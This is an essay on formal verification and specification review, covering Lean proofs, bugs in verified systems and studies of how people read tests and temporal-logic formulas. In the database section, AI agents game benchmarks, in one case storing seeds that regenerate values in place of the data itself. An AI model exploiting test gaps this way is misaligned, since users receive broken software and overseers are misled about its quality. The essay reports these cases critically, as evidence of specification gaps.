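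The statement of the theorem takes five lines. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) gave a similarly short statement in Lean seven years earlier, with a placeholder for the proofs. But the statement refers to a list of 18 infinite families and 26 sporadic groups, which fit none of the families, and someone has to define each of these.

According to the Xena post, the file with Axiom's statement imports more than 250,000 lines in more than 900 files from an AI-written library. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He considers the proof the best evidence that the statement is right.

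That is reasonable evidence that none of the sporadic group definitions describes the wrong group, because the real group would then be missing from the list and it should be impossible to prove the list complete. A definition that was too broad would be harder to detect this way. In the worst case, it would cover every finite simple group and make the theorem trivially true.

Shorter definitions would not necessarily help. A mathematician in the Zulip Chat Archive (2024) expected the sporadic groups to be easy to define, because they all have compact descriptions, but expected proving anything about them to be much harder. One kind of compact description lists a few basic transformations and the equations they satisfy. A reader can copy it correctly from a textbook and still be unable to tell which group it defines.

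Independent work could provide a better check. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) builds 15 of the 26 sporadic groups and proves the size of each. If someone proved that these groups matched Axiom's, any mistake would have to appear in both versions. Readers could also compare the proven sizes with published tables, which takes less time than checking every line of a definition. The other 11 groups, including the largest, the Monster, would still need to be checked some other way.

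How much a reviewer has to read depends largely on what the library already contains. Reservoir's *odd-order* (2026) describes a Lean proof that every finite group with an odd number of elements is solvable, meaning it can be built up in simple stages. The repository has about 841,000 lines, many of them for other results from the same textbooks. But the statement takes only two lines, because all its terms were already defined in Lean's mathematics library, Mathlib. A Lean benchmark also already included its own version of the statement, and the benchmark's comparator accepted the proof.

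By contrast, just stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, takes more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib, according to the Xena post. The statement is short in a textbook, but the formal version must also define ideas that mathematicians use routinely and that Mathlib doesn't yet include.

Software can need long statements too. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that checking the statement of a full cryptographic protocol can mean auditing a thousand lines of Lean. In Succinct's project, people spent most of their time on statements and definitions, which took dozens of rounds of careful review. Even so, the whole formalisation took one to two times as long as writing the original paper, whereas about ten times is common. The company found this much easier than checking every argument in the paper by hand.

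### A worked calculation

Suppose, as an illustration with invented figures, that a program has 10,000 lines of code and a 500-line specification. The ratio appears to be 20. But the specification uses 1,500 lines of definitions that nobody on the team has read before, and the proof depends on a 1,000-line model of the machine. The ratio is then:

10,000 ÷ (500 + 1,500 + 1,000) = 3.3

The specification is a sixth of the reading, so halving its length would raise the ratio only to 3.6. Removing the need to read the definitions would raise it to 6.7.

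Reading the specification may also take more effort than its line count suggests. If each line of formal notation took twice as long to read as a line of code, the team would finish only about 1.7 times as fast as by reading the code. If the definitions used familiar ideas and the code was full of pointers, the team could finish more than 3.3 times as fast.

### Reusing definitions

The calculation improves when several programs share the same definitions and machine model, because people have to read the shared parts only once. With the same invented figures:

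| Programs | Total code | Total reading | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 3,000 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 10 |
| 20 | 200,000 | 12,500 | 16 |

The ratio approaches 20 but never reaches it, since every program still needs its own specification. The saving also depends on the shared parts being the same. A team that moved to a different processor would have to read a new machine model.

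A group of tasks can sometimes also share a specification. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes how AI translated all 1,276 statements in a textbook from Rocq to Lean. A correct translation must preserve the original's meaning, so the team could define correctness once for the whole group instead of 1,276 times. The team needed about two person-days for work it estimates would have taken 2.75 person-years by hand. Anthropic's no-crash theorems likewise use one rule and one machine model for 239 programs. Most new features have no original to compare with, so they cannot use this shortcut.

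Larger libraries should make more definitions available for reuse. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* (2026) describes a second proof from the company behind the finite-group proof, released in November 2026. It covers a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry in about 16 million lines of Lean. Each item has a tag that links it to the matching passage in the original, so readers can find the text to check a definition against. But reuse saves reading only when someone trustworthy has already checked the definitions against the original. Reservoir's odd-order page warns that AI wrote nearly all of its code, that people have not reviewed all of it, and that readers should still be sceptical about whether its statements match the textbooks.

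Specifications can also be reused within a single program. A *class invariant* is a condition that must hold for every object of a certain kind before and after each operation on it. Lahiri argues that one well-chosen class invariant can replace hundreds of specifications for individual functions. For example, if a program keeps a list of appointments in order of time, one invariant can state that the list is sorted. Without it, the specification of every function that adds, moves or cancels an appointment would have to repeat the rule, and a reviewer would have to notice if the rule was missing from any of them.

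An invariant describes what stays true, but not what each operation achieves. A function that ignored every request to add an appointment would still keep the list sorted. The reviewer therefore also needs a short postcondition for adding, which requires the new appointment to be in the list and the old ones to remain. The invariant saves the most reading when many functions have to preserve the same property.

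### When requirements change

How a change affects the ratio depends on what changes. Suppose the team with the 10,000-line program rewrites 5,000 lines over a year, solely to make them faster. A code reviewer would have read 15,000 lines by then. Someone relying on the specification would still have read 3,000, because the results haven't changed. The ratio therefore rises from 3.3 to 5.

Now suppose the team rewrites those 5,000 lines to implement new business rules, which add 2,500 lines to the specification. The reading grows to 5,500 lines, and the ratio falls to 2.7.

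Even a specification for stable software can change a lot before it settles. During the first stage of the seL4 proof, the team made about 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the more detailed one. About half of these changes concerned bugs in the algorithms or design, and the rest made verification easier. While verifying the C code later, the team changed the specifications again to show limits that users needed to know about, such as the maximum size of certain identifiers. A reviewer who had approved the first draft would have had to read all these changes too.

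The machine model can also change. Amazon is building a verified compiler for Trainium, its AI chip. Each generation of the chip has several hundred instructions, and their description changes several times a week. A team working with an established processor can read the model once and use it for years of programs, but the Trainium team has to keep checking its model against a chip whose design is still changing.

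## What conforming code can still get wrong

A specification is often shorter than the code because it leaves some things undecided. Even if the checking works perfectly, code that matches its type signature, passes its tests or comes with a valid proof can still be wrong wherever the specification allows more than one program. For small functions, those programs can be counted.

### Counting the functions that fit a type

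A Boolean is either true or false. A function that takes a Boolean and returns a Boolean has two possible outputs for each of two inputs, so there are four such functions. One returns its input, one returns the opposite, one always returns true, and one always returns false. Two tests, one for each input, are enough to tell which one a programmer has written.

A byte has 256 possible values, so there are 256²⁵⁶ functions from one byte to one byte, a number with 617 digits. Each test on a new input fixes one output and divides the number of remaining functions by only 256. After ten tests, the number remaining still has 593 digits. After 255 tests, 256 functions remain, because the output for the untested input could be any byte.

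A general rule can narrow down the possible functions far more than a single test can. Suppose the output must never be smaller than the input. Input 0 then has 256 possible outputs, input 1 has 255, and input 255 has only one, which leaves 256 × 255 × … × 1 functions. This rule shrinks the total by about as much as 45 tests would. A rule that the output must be the input plus one, except that 255 gives 0, leaves only one function.

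These numbers make testing look worse than it is, because they treat every function as equally likely. Someone trying to add one to a byte might mishandle 255, but would never write most of the other functions by accident. A few well-chosen tests can catch the likely mistakes. This defence of testing depends on the programmer or model trying to write the intended function, not just to pass the tests.

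### What a generic type rules out

Some signatures allow far fewer functions. A *generic* function works on values of any type, and its signature uses a letter such as *a* to stand for that type. For example, "*a* to *a*" means that the function returns a value of the same type as its input. In a language where every function finishes running and has no side effects (actions besides returning a result, such as writing to a file), only the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, fits this signature.

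The function can't add one to its input or always return 0, because the input might be text. The input is the only value it has that is certain to be of the right type.

Philip Wadler's paper *Theorems for free!* (1989) shows how to derive facts like this from a type alone, using a property known as *parametricity*. If *f* has the type "*a* to *a*", then for every function *h* from one type to another,

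*f(h(x)) = h(f(x))*

Applying *h* before *f* gives the same result as applying it after. Take a type with only one value, written •, and let *h* turn • into some value *v*. *f* must return • when given •, because that type has no other value. Therefore *f(v) = f(h(•)) = h(f(•)) = h(•) = v*. Since *v* could be anything, *f* returns every input unchanged.

The type "list of *a* to list of *a*" allows more. A function of this type can reverse the list, drop elements or repeat them, but it can't invent new elements or examine the ones it is given. The list's length alone therefore determines which positions the function keeps and in what order, so a single test can show what it does to every list of that length. If the function turns [1,2,3] into [3,2,1], it reverses every list of three elements, whether they are numbers, names or photos, but it may do something else to lists of four.

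A function that removes duplicates can't have this type, because it has to treat [1,2,3] and [2,2,3] differently even though they are equally long. Its signature has to require elements that can be compared for equality. The function still can't invent elements, but what it returns can now depend on which elements are equal. A function that keeps one copy of each number and a function that removes every copy of any repeated number both fit this signature.

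Most programmers don't work under Wadler's conditions. In Python or Java, a function that appears to return its input unchanged could also crash, run forever or send a copy to someone else's server first. Lean's signatures reveal some of this, because a function's type normally has to show whether it uses files or the network. But even a function that meets all of Wadler's conditions could take an hour to return its input.

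### Speed and memory

A formal specification can determine every output and still omit things that users care about. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. The specification requires the output (*x* + *y*) mod 256, and an engineer could check all 65,536 pairs of inputs. Those checks would show whether the outputs are correct, but the specification would need separate requirements for how long the circuit takes, how much power it uses, how well it tolerates heat and what it does after a fault.

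Code can also meet its specification and still be slow. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes how AI agents repeatedly rewrote lean-zip, the Lean version of the zlib compression library, to make it faster, while Lean checked the proof after every change. The proof would have been equally valid for a much slower version. In one benchmark, lean-zip compressed 212 MB of files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a Rust library. Other libraries were faster still, and lean-zip used more memory.

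Benchmarks can miss slow code too. *AIChilles* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 30 programs that AI systems had rewritten to get higher benchmark scores. Its tool looked for valid workloads on which a new program did worse than the human-written original, and it found 49 distinct weaknesses. In 25 cases the new program was much slower, in 11 it used much more memory, in seven it crashed or gave invalid results, and in six it gave worse solutions.

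One of the original programs assigned AI models to processors by looking at each processor once per model. With *M* models and *G* processors, that takes about *M* × *G* steps. An AI-written replacement looked at all the other processors again for each candidate processor, which takes about *M* × *G*² steps. For 100 models and 50 processors, the replacement takes about 250,000 steps instead of 5,000. The benchmark rewarded well-balanced assignments and didn't penalise the extra time.

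Zhou and colleagues searched for bad workloads, so their results don't show how often users would run into one. When they penalised weaknesses while the AI was rewriting the programs, the final programs avoided the weaknesses but lost some of their improvement over the originals.

A specification can state a limit and still omit something obvious. In *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents build custom databases. One specification set an 8 GB memory limit. The first working version used all 8 GB while idle and ran out of memory within 30 seconds of the evaluation, because nobody had told the agent to leave any spare. Once the specification asked for spare memory, the agent left about 15% free.

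### Secrets and extra behaviour

A password checker meets an obvious specification if it accepts the right password and rejects all others. Suppose it compares the letters in order and stops at the first mismatch. A guess with the right first letter then takes slightly longer to fail, and an attacker who can measure the difference can work out the password one letter at a time. For eight lowercase letters, this takes at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses, instead of up to 26⁸, or about 209 billion.

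An ordinary postcondition can't rule this out, because it describes one run of the function and the leak appears only in a comparison between runs. The missing requirement is that, for every guess *g* and any two stored passwords *p₁* and *p₂* of the same length,

*time(g, p₁) = time(g, p₂)*

Code can also do things that nobody thought to forbid. Suppose the specification of a bank transfer requires the payer's balance to fall by the amount sent and the payee's balance to rise by the same amount. Code that also empties a third customer's account would still conform to this specification. The usual remedy is to add a *frame condition*, a rule about what must stay the same. Here, it would require every other balance to remain unchanged. Dafny applies such a rule to objects by default, so a method can change an existing object only if its specification lists that object as one it may modify.

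A frame condition protects only what the specification describes. If the specification covers account balances but not the network, the transfer code could still send the balances to someone else. A team can prevent that without a proof by running the code with no network access. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, similarly argues that removing an AI agent's credentials for a sensitive system is a stronger safeguard than telling it not to use the system.

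### False assumptions about the environment

Krentsel and colleagues use *requirement gap* for the difference between what people want and what they write down, and *model gap* for the difference between the conditions that a proof or test assumes and those in which the program runs. For example, a proof that a database survives a power cut may assume that the disk saves data immediately on command, but some disks don't. A program can also become wrong later if a software update leaves it with less memory than it had when the team checked it.

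A proof covers only what its model allows, so it can't show that the model is complete. Adding detail helps, but a proof can't show that the larger model is complete either. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) therefore leaves both problems to human approval and evidence from running systems. Fedorin (2026) similarly concludes in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language* that whether a specification suits its purpose usually depends on the outside world, so designing a better programming language can't easily settle the question.

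### The database that stopped storing data

In Liu and colleagues' project, agents repeatedly redesigned a simple database that stores values under keys. After about 12 rounds without progress, one version ran about six times faster. It passed the correctness tests, but a human reviewer, surprised by the improvement, read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that reads stored values.

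The agent had noticed that the benchmark calculated each value from its key and a small number called a seed. The new version stored a 16-byte seed for each key instead of the value, which it recalculated on each read. The answers were correct, and the whole workload now fitted in memory. In a typical specification from the project, 250 million values of 100 bytes each would take up 25 GB, while the seeds would take up 4 GB. The database would have been useless to a real customer, whose data can't be recalculated from a seed.

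In another run, every key in the test data was a whole number from a tightly packed range. The agent used the last bits of each key as its storage position, which was fast because no two keys collided. With most other kinds of key, the database would have silently returned wrong values.

Krentsel and colleagues attribute the first failure to gaps in both the specification, which didn't say that the database had to store whatever values its users supplied, and the benchmark, whose values were unrealistically predictable. They add that a machine-checked proof would not have closed either gap. That is true in general, but this example is stronger evidence against the tests than against proof. Liu and colleagues already had the rule that reading a key returns the last value written to it, but the tests checked it only on values that the database could predict. If the rule applies to every possible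 value, no proof that the database followed it could have succeeded, because there are far fewer 16-byte seeds than 100-byte values.

Even with a proof of that rule, a database that loses everything in a power cut would have passed unless the specification also required the data to survive one. A person discovered the missing data by reading the code, but only after the speed had looked suspicious. A smaller speedup might not have attracted attention.

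### A buffer overflow under verified code

In April 2026 Kiran Gopinathan had Claude search lean-zip for bugs, and described the results in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. Gopinathan first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not give up on code it knew was verified. Claude then ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, making nearly 106 million test runs. It also wrote 48 files by hand, based on known attacks on zlib.

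It found two bugs. The more serious one was in the Lean runtime, in a function that reserves memory for arrays. The function adds 24 bytes for its own records to the size that the program requests. If a program requests the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum is too large to store and wraps round:

(2⁶⁴ − 1) + 24 = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which the computer stores as 23

The runtime therefore reserves 23 bytes, and the program reads a file into that space as if the space were enormous. A 156-byte ZIP file that lists a false size for its contents can trigger the overflow. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 released up to then, so other Lean programs were at risk too. Lean's developers had a proposed fix under review when Gopinathan wrote about the bug.

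The second bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives. No theorems covered that part. If the size listed in a file was billions of gigabytes, lean-zip tried to reserve that much memory and crashed. The standard `unzip` program avoids this by first comparing the listed size with the size of the file.

Claude found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, including the code without theorems. Gopinathan considers this the remarkable result, but it isn't due entirely to the proof. The Lean language itself prevents most memory errors, even in programs without theorems. The main theorem is about recovering the original data, not memory safety, and it applies only to data that lean-zip has compressed itself. An attacker would send a file that no compressor had produced.

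### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system spreads its work over several computers, which have to cooperate even when messages get lost or a machine crashes. All three had machine-checked proofs that they followed complicated protocols for doing this. After more than eight months of reading and testing, the researchers had found 16 bugs:

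| System | Specification | Verification tools | Shim layer | Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Verdi | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Chapar | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 11 | 0 |

The *shim layer* is the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Nine of its 11 bugs made servers crash or hang. Verdi regularly saved a copy of its data, but it erased the old copy before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between could destroy both. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers communicated through UDP, which can lose or repeat messages. When the network repeated an old update, the server applied it again and could overwrite newer data.

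IronFleet's specification bug concerned repeated requests. If a client asks a server to add one to a counter and gets no reply, the client sends the request again, and the server should add one only once. The code did this correctly, but the specification didn't require it. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of code to remove this protection against repeats, and the verifier still accepted the program. Chapar's specification bug was in an example program, which contained a check that could never fail.

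Two of the bugs in IronFleet's tools together caused the build tool to accept any program, including one that asserted a falsehood. The package contained a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed on startup. The build tool read an earlier message reporting no errors and stopped before it reached the message about the crash.

None of the 16 bugs was in the protocols. Fonseca and colleagues also looked at a year of bug reports for four widely used systems without proofs, and found 12 protocol bugs among 555 reports. They caution against comparing the totals, because those systems are much larger and have far more users. In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Jones (2017) objects that the fair comparison is with other methods given the same resources. That is a good objection to any claim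 that proof was the best use of the developers' time, but it doesn't explain why months of searching found no protocol bugs in the verified systems.

### Whether "formally verified" means too much

Keles distrusts the phrase "formally verified" because a proof is a claim about every possible input, and one mistake in the definitions or the model can invalidate it. He has more confidence in bug reports, because a person can check the one example that is said to fail.

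Keles thinks the phrase "formally verified software" used to be safer to rely on because verification took so much work that researchers' reputations depended on proving something worthwhile. Other experts also reviewed the results and built on them. He guesses that AI has increased the amount of software in the world tenfold and the amount of "formally verified software" perhaps a thousandfold, far more than those experts could examine.

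The cases above support him. For lean-zip, the phrase means that compressed data can be recovered, and for Verdi it means that the servers follow their protocol. Tolmach and Klaus show that the phrase can mean several things even for a single queue shared by several threads. The proof could be about memory errors, the order in which items leave the queue, or whether one thread can block another. It could also assume that the computer never runs out of memory. A queue proved free of memory errors could still return items in the wrong order.

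Naming the proven properties, as Keles recommends, would clearly help, but IronFleet shows that it may not be enough. Its developers named their property, *linearizability*, which roughly means that several servers behave like one. Fonseca and colleagues thought this included carrying out each request only once, but the developers did not. Someone who depended on the difference would have had to read the formal definition. The developers later added a comment explaining what the specification left out.

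### The case that proof moves bugs to a smaller place

Supporters of verification can reply that these bugs were where one would expect them. Both lean-zip bugs were outside the code that the theorems covered. The bugs in the three distributed systems were mostly in the code and specifications around the verified part. This surrounding material typically came to only a few hundred lines, so a team can concentrate its testing there. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for those parts alone that can detect 13 of the 16 bugs. They found no shim-layer bugs in IronFleet, which had the least unverified code of the three systems.

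Fonseca and colleagues point out that a verified component can violate a proven property only if the code contains a bug and the specification or verifier contains another that hides it. Some of the trusted parts are shared, so a fix to the Lean runtime protects every program that uses the new version.

Fonseca and colleagues did not look for bugs in the operating systems or hardware, so their study can't show that the rest of the trusted base was sound. Even when people know where bugs might be, they may not look there. Every Lean proof about a running program already depended on the runtime, yet its overflow bug was in every version of Lean 4 until Gopinathan's search.

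The reply also applies only to properties that somebody has proved. A Verdi server could crash while helping another that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, because a function from verified code ran out of memory while building a list of the missing requests. Fonseca and colleagues count this as a shim-layer bug because the proof had ignored the runtime's limits, but nobody could have found it by reading only the unverified code. A slow loop or a password check that leaks its secret could likewise be anywhere in a verified program.

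For problems like these, Krentsel and colleagues recommend checks that continue after release. A team can give a new version to a few users first, watch its speed and memory use, and go back to the old version if something goes wrong. In the database project, a monitor could have compared the values users read with the values they had written. It would have raised an alarm as soon as someone read back a value the database couldn't recalculate.

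## Whether people can recognise a wrong specification

If nobody reads the code, a mistake in the specification will reach users unless someone reading the specification notices it. Tolmach and Klaus argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part of verification becomes choosing the right specification, model and assumptions. In studies, people were much better at judging tests than formulas.

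### Judging tests before choosing a program

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, studied TiCoder, a tool that asks programmers what they want before it shows them any code. The programmer describes a function in English, and a model writes a set of candidate programs and a set of tests. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate and looks for the test that divides the candidates most evenly. If *p* candidates pass a test and *f* fail it, then

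*score = min(p, f) ÷ max(p, f)*

If five of ten candidates pass a test and five fail, the test scores 1, and either answer from the programmer removes half of them. If nine pass, the test scores only 1/9, because one of the two answers would remove just one candidate. The programmer says whether the test is right or wrong, or that the function was never meant to handle that input. TiCoder then removes the candidates that contradict the answer, and can present another test.

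One exercise asks for a function that recognises "sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". Some candidate functions accept `aa_bb_cc`, while others accept only strings with two sequences, such as `aa_bb`. Deciding whether the function should accept `aa_bb_cc` is much easier for a programmer than finding the difference in the candidates' code.

Fifteen programmers took part in the experiment. Lahiri, who worked on the study, later called them professional developers, but the study lists six people from industry and nine from academia. Each of them did three short Python tasks. For each task there were five programs, one correct and four with bugs that GPT-3.5 had produced, and participants had 15 minutes to find the correct one. They could run the programs but not edit them. Each participant worked in a different way on each task:

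| What participants did | Correct answers | Average time | Mental load they reported (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared the five programs | 40% | 328 seconds | 45 |
| Judged two tests as right or wrong, then chose from the remaining programs | 84% | 284 seconds | 28 |
| Supplied the outputs for two tests, then chose from the remaining programs | 64% | 254 seconds | 30 |

The rise from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, even though each figure comes from at most 15 answers. The rise to 64% was not significant, and neither were the differences in time. Part of the improvement came from having fewer programs to compare. People who judged the tests correctly had three or four programs left, which raised the chance of guessing right from 20% to 25–33%, but that gain of 5–13 percentage points is too small to explain a rise of 44.

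One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For [1,2,4,6] the answer is 0. Everyone who saw a test with 0 already filled in accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3, the first gap inside the list. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have accepted 3 if the tool had suggested it. In another task, everyone who had to judge the two suggested tests correctly rejected both. One of them required the function to accept `Hello_world`, despite the capital letter. People can evidently spot a blatant mistake in an example, but when they approve a plausible example, they may only have found nothing odd about it.

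If a programmer answers a question wrongly, TiCoder removes every correct program. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore want programmers to be able to skip questions they are unsure about.

To test the method on more exercises, the researchers replaced the person with a hidden reference solution that always answered correctly. On a set of 427 Python exercises, one right-or-wrong answer raised GPT-4's success rate from 67% to 82%, and five answers raised it to 84%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the first question. Real people would have made some mistakes, so these figures are an upper limit for that model.

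### Predicting what a formula allows

People did far worse in an experiment with formulas written in signal temporal logic, a notation for what a system must do and when (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023, *STL*). A formula might require a robot to stay away from a wall for the first ten seconds and reach a door within twenty.

The 62 participants came from a pool of volunteers at MIT and from research groups that work on formal methods. Each saw a grid set up for a game of capture the flag and a specification of how the blue team could move. To win, the blue team had to avoid the red players, who never moved, and bring a flag home. Participants had to choose one of three answers:

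- The specification is valid, because every plan that meets it wins.
- It is invalid, because no plan can meet it.
- It is invalid, because some plans that meet it lose.

Each participant judged 30 specifications and got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would have given 33%, but half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have given about 50%.

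Participants leaned towards calling specifications valid. They were right about valid specifications more than half the time, but wrong more than half the time about specifications that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. This is a poor way to review a specification, because a specification is wrong if it allows even one losing plan.

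Some participants saw a specification as a formula, some as indented English text and some as a decision tree, and the format changed from case to case. Participants preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole problem. If a model translates its formulas into English, reviewers may be more comfortable but no better at finding mistakes.

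People who knew more about formal methods scored somewhat higher (the correlation was 0.28), but scores varied a lot even among the 13 who knew the subject well. The researchers had lowered some people's self-rated familiarity, since a few had counted everyday arithmetic as formal logic. The 13 were also very confident, and no less so when they were wrong. Specialists would presumably read the specifications for critical systems, but their confidence would be a poor guide to whether those specifications were right. One such system is the infrastructure that AI runs on, which Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) describes as a possible use for formal methods.

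The 45% is not an estimate of how often a professional reviewer would be right. The task was new to all the participants, and they had little at stake, earning 67 cents for each right answer, with a $25 bonus for whoever got the most right. Many postconditions would also be easier to check, because this task required people to imagine every plan that the formula allowed. But the specifications were only 17 to 49 symbols long, and real ones are often much longer.

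Siu and colleagues didn't test whether people would have done better reading a program that controlled the blue team, so the result doesn't show whether specifications are easier to judge than code. But it does undermine the common assumption that formal specifications are easy to understand because each symbol has an exact meaning. The researchers found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this kind of claim about temporal logic, and none had tested it on anyone but the paper's own authors.

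### How people misread temporal logic

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, looked for the specific mistakes behind such results. Two of them had attended a talk on robot planning where the speaker made an error while introducing linear temporal logic (LTL). Neither the speaker nor the audience noticed, although many of them knew something about the subject.

LTL uses a few operators, such as *always*, *eventually*, *next state* and *until*, to describe a sequence of states. Their formal meanings can differ from ordinary English. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example `not(cookie) until homework-done`. A child who never does the homework and never eats a cookie seems to obey this rule, but in LTL the child breaks it, because *until* also requires the homework to be done eventually. In one round of the 2022 study,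 half of the students translating formulas into English made this kind of mistake.

Other people misread *until* as requiring the first condition to stop being true as soon as the second became true, which would force the child to eat a cookie the moment the homework was finished. LTL allows the first condition to stay true after that point, but doesn't require it.

People also read formulas as if they began with *always* when they didn't. One formula requires that if a red light is on, it is also on three steps later. Without *always* in front, the formula applies only to the first state, but several students and researchers read it as a rule for the whole sequence. A reviewer who made this mistake would approve a specification that checks a system only once, thinking it checked continuously.

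Another formula does begin with *always* and requires that whenever the red light is on, it is off at the next step and on again at the one after. A light that never comes on satisfies this formula, because the rule applies only when the light is on, but some people said the formula makes the light blink forever.

When describing linear temporal logic (LTL) formulas in English, 57 students got 23% wrong, and 29 researchers who had used LTL before got 15% wrong. Both groups made more mistakes when writing formulas from English, with the students getting 47% wrong and the researchers 28%. This supports having a model write the formulas and a person read them, provided that the model makes fewer mistakes than people do. But even the researchers misdescribed some of the formulas, which were short.

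In a later study, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, compared reading and writing with an easier task. People saw a formula and one example sequence, and had to say whether the sequence satisfied the formula. The table gives the share of wrong answers:

| Group | Judging an example | Describing a formula | Writing a formula |
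|---|---|---|---|
| 22 students on a British course, 2023 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| 18 students on the same course, 2024 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| 24 respondents from a research symposium and its circle | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| 31 American students who had only read a textbook | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| 24 students on the same American course, after a lecture | 20% | 39% | 63% |

The groups answered different sets of questions, so the rows can't be used to rank the groups. In every row, though, people made the fewest errors when judging an example.

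Some of that advantage comes from guessing, because a guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time, while a guessed description is almost always wrong. A rough correction is to assume one lucky guess about an example for every wrong one, which makes the share of examples people didn't understand twice the error rate. That share is 4–6% for the British students, still far below their 16% for descriptions. For the researchers it is about 17%, only slightly below their 20% for descriptions. For the American students after the lecture it is 40%, no better than their result for descriptions. Examples were clearly easier for people who had studied the logic carefully, but beginners may have gained little.

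The two kinds of experiment also used examples differently. TiCoder's users compared an example with what they wanted and needed no formula. Greenman and colleagues asked people to compare an example with a formula, so anyone who misunderstood the formula could get the answer wrong.

Siu and colleagues reanalysed the example questions from the 2022 study and found a bias similar to the one in their own experiment. People had more trouble with examples that violated the formula, and in one round they were not significantly more likely to be right than wrong about them.

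### A postcondition that experts rated strong

A mistake in a specification can be as small as one character. Lahiri describes a Dafny specification that GPT-4 wrote for a function that returns the elements two arrays have in common. Expert reviewers rated it "strong". Its main line requires, for every *x*,

`x in result ==> (InArray(a, x) && InArray(b, x))`

and a second line forbids repeats in the result. The arrow `==>` means "implies", so the first line requires everything in the result to come from both arrays. It is easy to read this as "the result contains the common elements", but the line doesn't require the result to contain anything. An empty list conforms whatever the arrays are, because it has no elements to check. A function could ignore both arrays, always return an empty list and come with a valid proof.

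The correct symbol is `<==>`, which means "if and only if". The result must then contain every element that appears in both arrays, and no others.

Like the people who thought the light had to blink, the reviewers overlooked that a rule starting with "if" is satisfied if its condition is never met. Siu and colleagues cite a study in which students on a specification course read Z, another formal language. The students interpreted its symbols correctly 89% of the time, but its logical implications only 79% of the time.

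Lahiri's automated checks found five errors that the reviewers had missed. The reviewers had labelled three specifications wrongly, and two others had become inconsistent through copying and pasting. These cases show that experts can overlook a serious fault in a two-line specification, but they don't give an error rate.

### Scoring a specification against tests

Lahiri found these faults by using tests to check the specification, instead of the code. Each test pairs an input *i* with a correct output *o*. A specification *S* is sound on a set of tests if

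*S(i, o)* is true for every test *(i, o)* in the set.

To measure completeness, a tool changes the correct outputs into other ones and counts how many of these the specification rejects:

*completeness = altered outputs that S rejects ÷ all altered outputs*

Suppose the arrays are [1,2,3] and [2,3,4], so the correct output is [2,3]. Both versions of the specification accept it, which makes both sound on this test. Four altered outputs show the difference between them:

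| Altered output | Fault | Version with `==>` | Version with `<==>` |
|---|---|---|---|
| [] | 2 and 3 are missing | Accepts | Rejects |
| [2] | 3 is missing | Accepts | Rejects |
| [2,3,4] | 4 is not in the first array | Rejects | Rejects |
| [2,2,3] | 2 appears twice | Rejects | Rejects |

The original version scores 2 ÷ 4, or 50%, and the corrected version scores 100%. A team can run this check before the function exists. The person who supplies the test only needs to know that the right answer is [2,3], and doesn't have to understand either arrow.

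The score depends heavily on which altered outputs the tool tries. If it had tried only the last two in the table, the faulty version would also have scored 100%. Lahiri therefore wants the alterations to resemble mistakes that people and AI systems make, which is hard to do for a new kind of program.

A perfect score isn't always desirable either. If the tool also tried [3,2], the corrected specification would accept it, and its score would fall to 4 ÷ 5, or 80%. Accepting [3,2] is correct if the user doesn't care about order, but it is another gap in the specification if the user does. The score is the same in both cases, so someone has to decide which one applies.

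Soundness has a similar limit, because a specification may reject correct behaviour that no test covers. Suppose the user wants to keep repeats, so that [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] should give [2,2]. The line that forbids repeats would reject this correct answer, but the test with [1,2,3] and [2,3,4] would not reveal this. In Lahiri's example of how TiCoder works, the tool prompts the user to say whether [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] should give [2,2], and the user says no.

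A computer can run a short Python postcondition on a test, but it can't always run a formal specification that covers infinitely many values or defines a condition in terms of itself. Lahiri's method evaluates many of these specifications symbolically, though existing verifiers still have trouble with some self-referring definitions on complicated inputs.

### What examples miss

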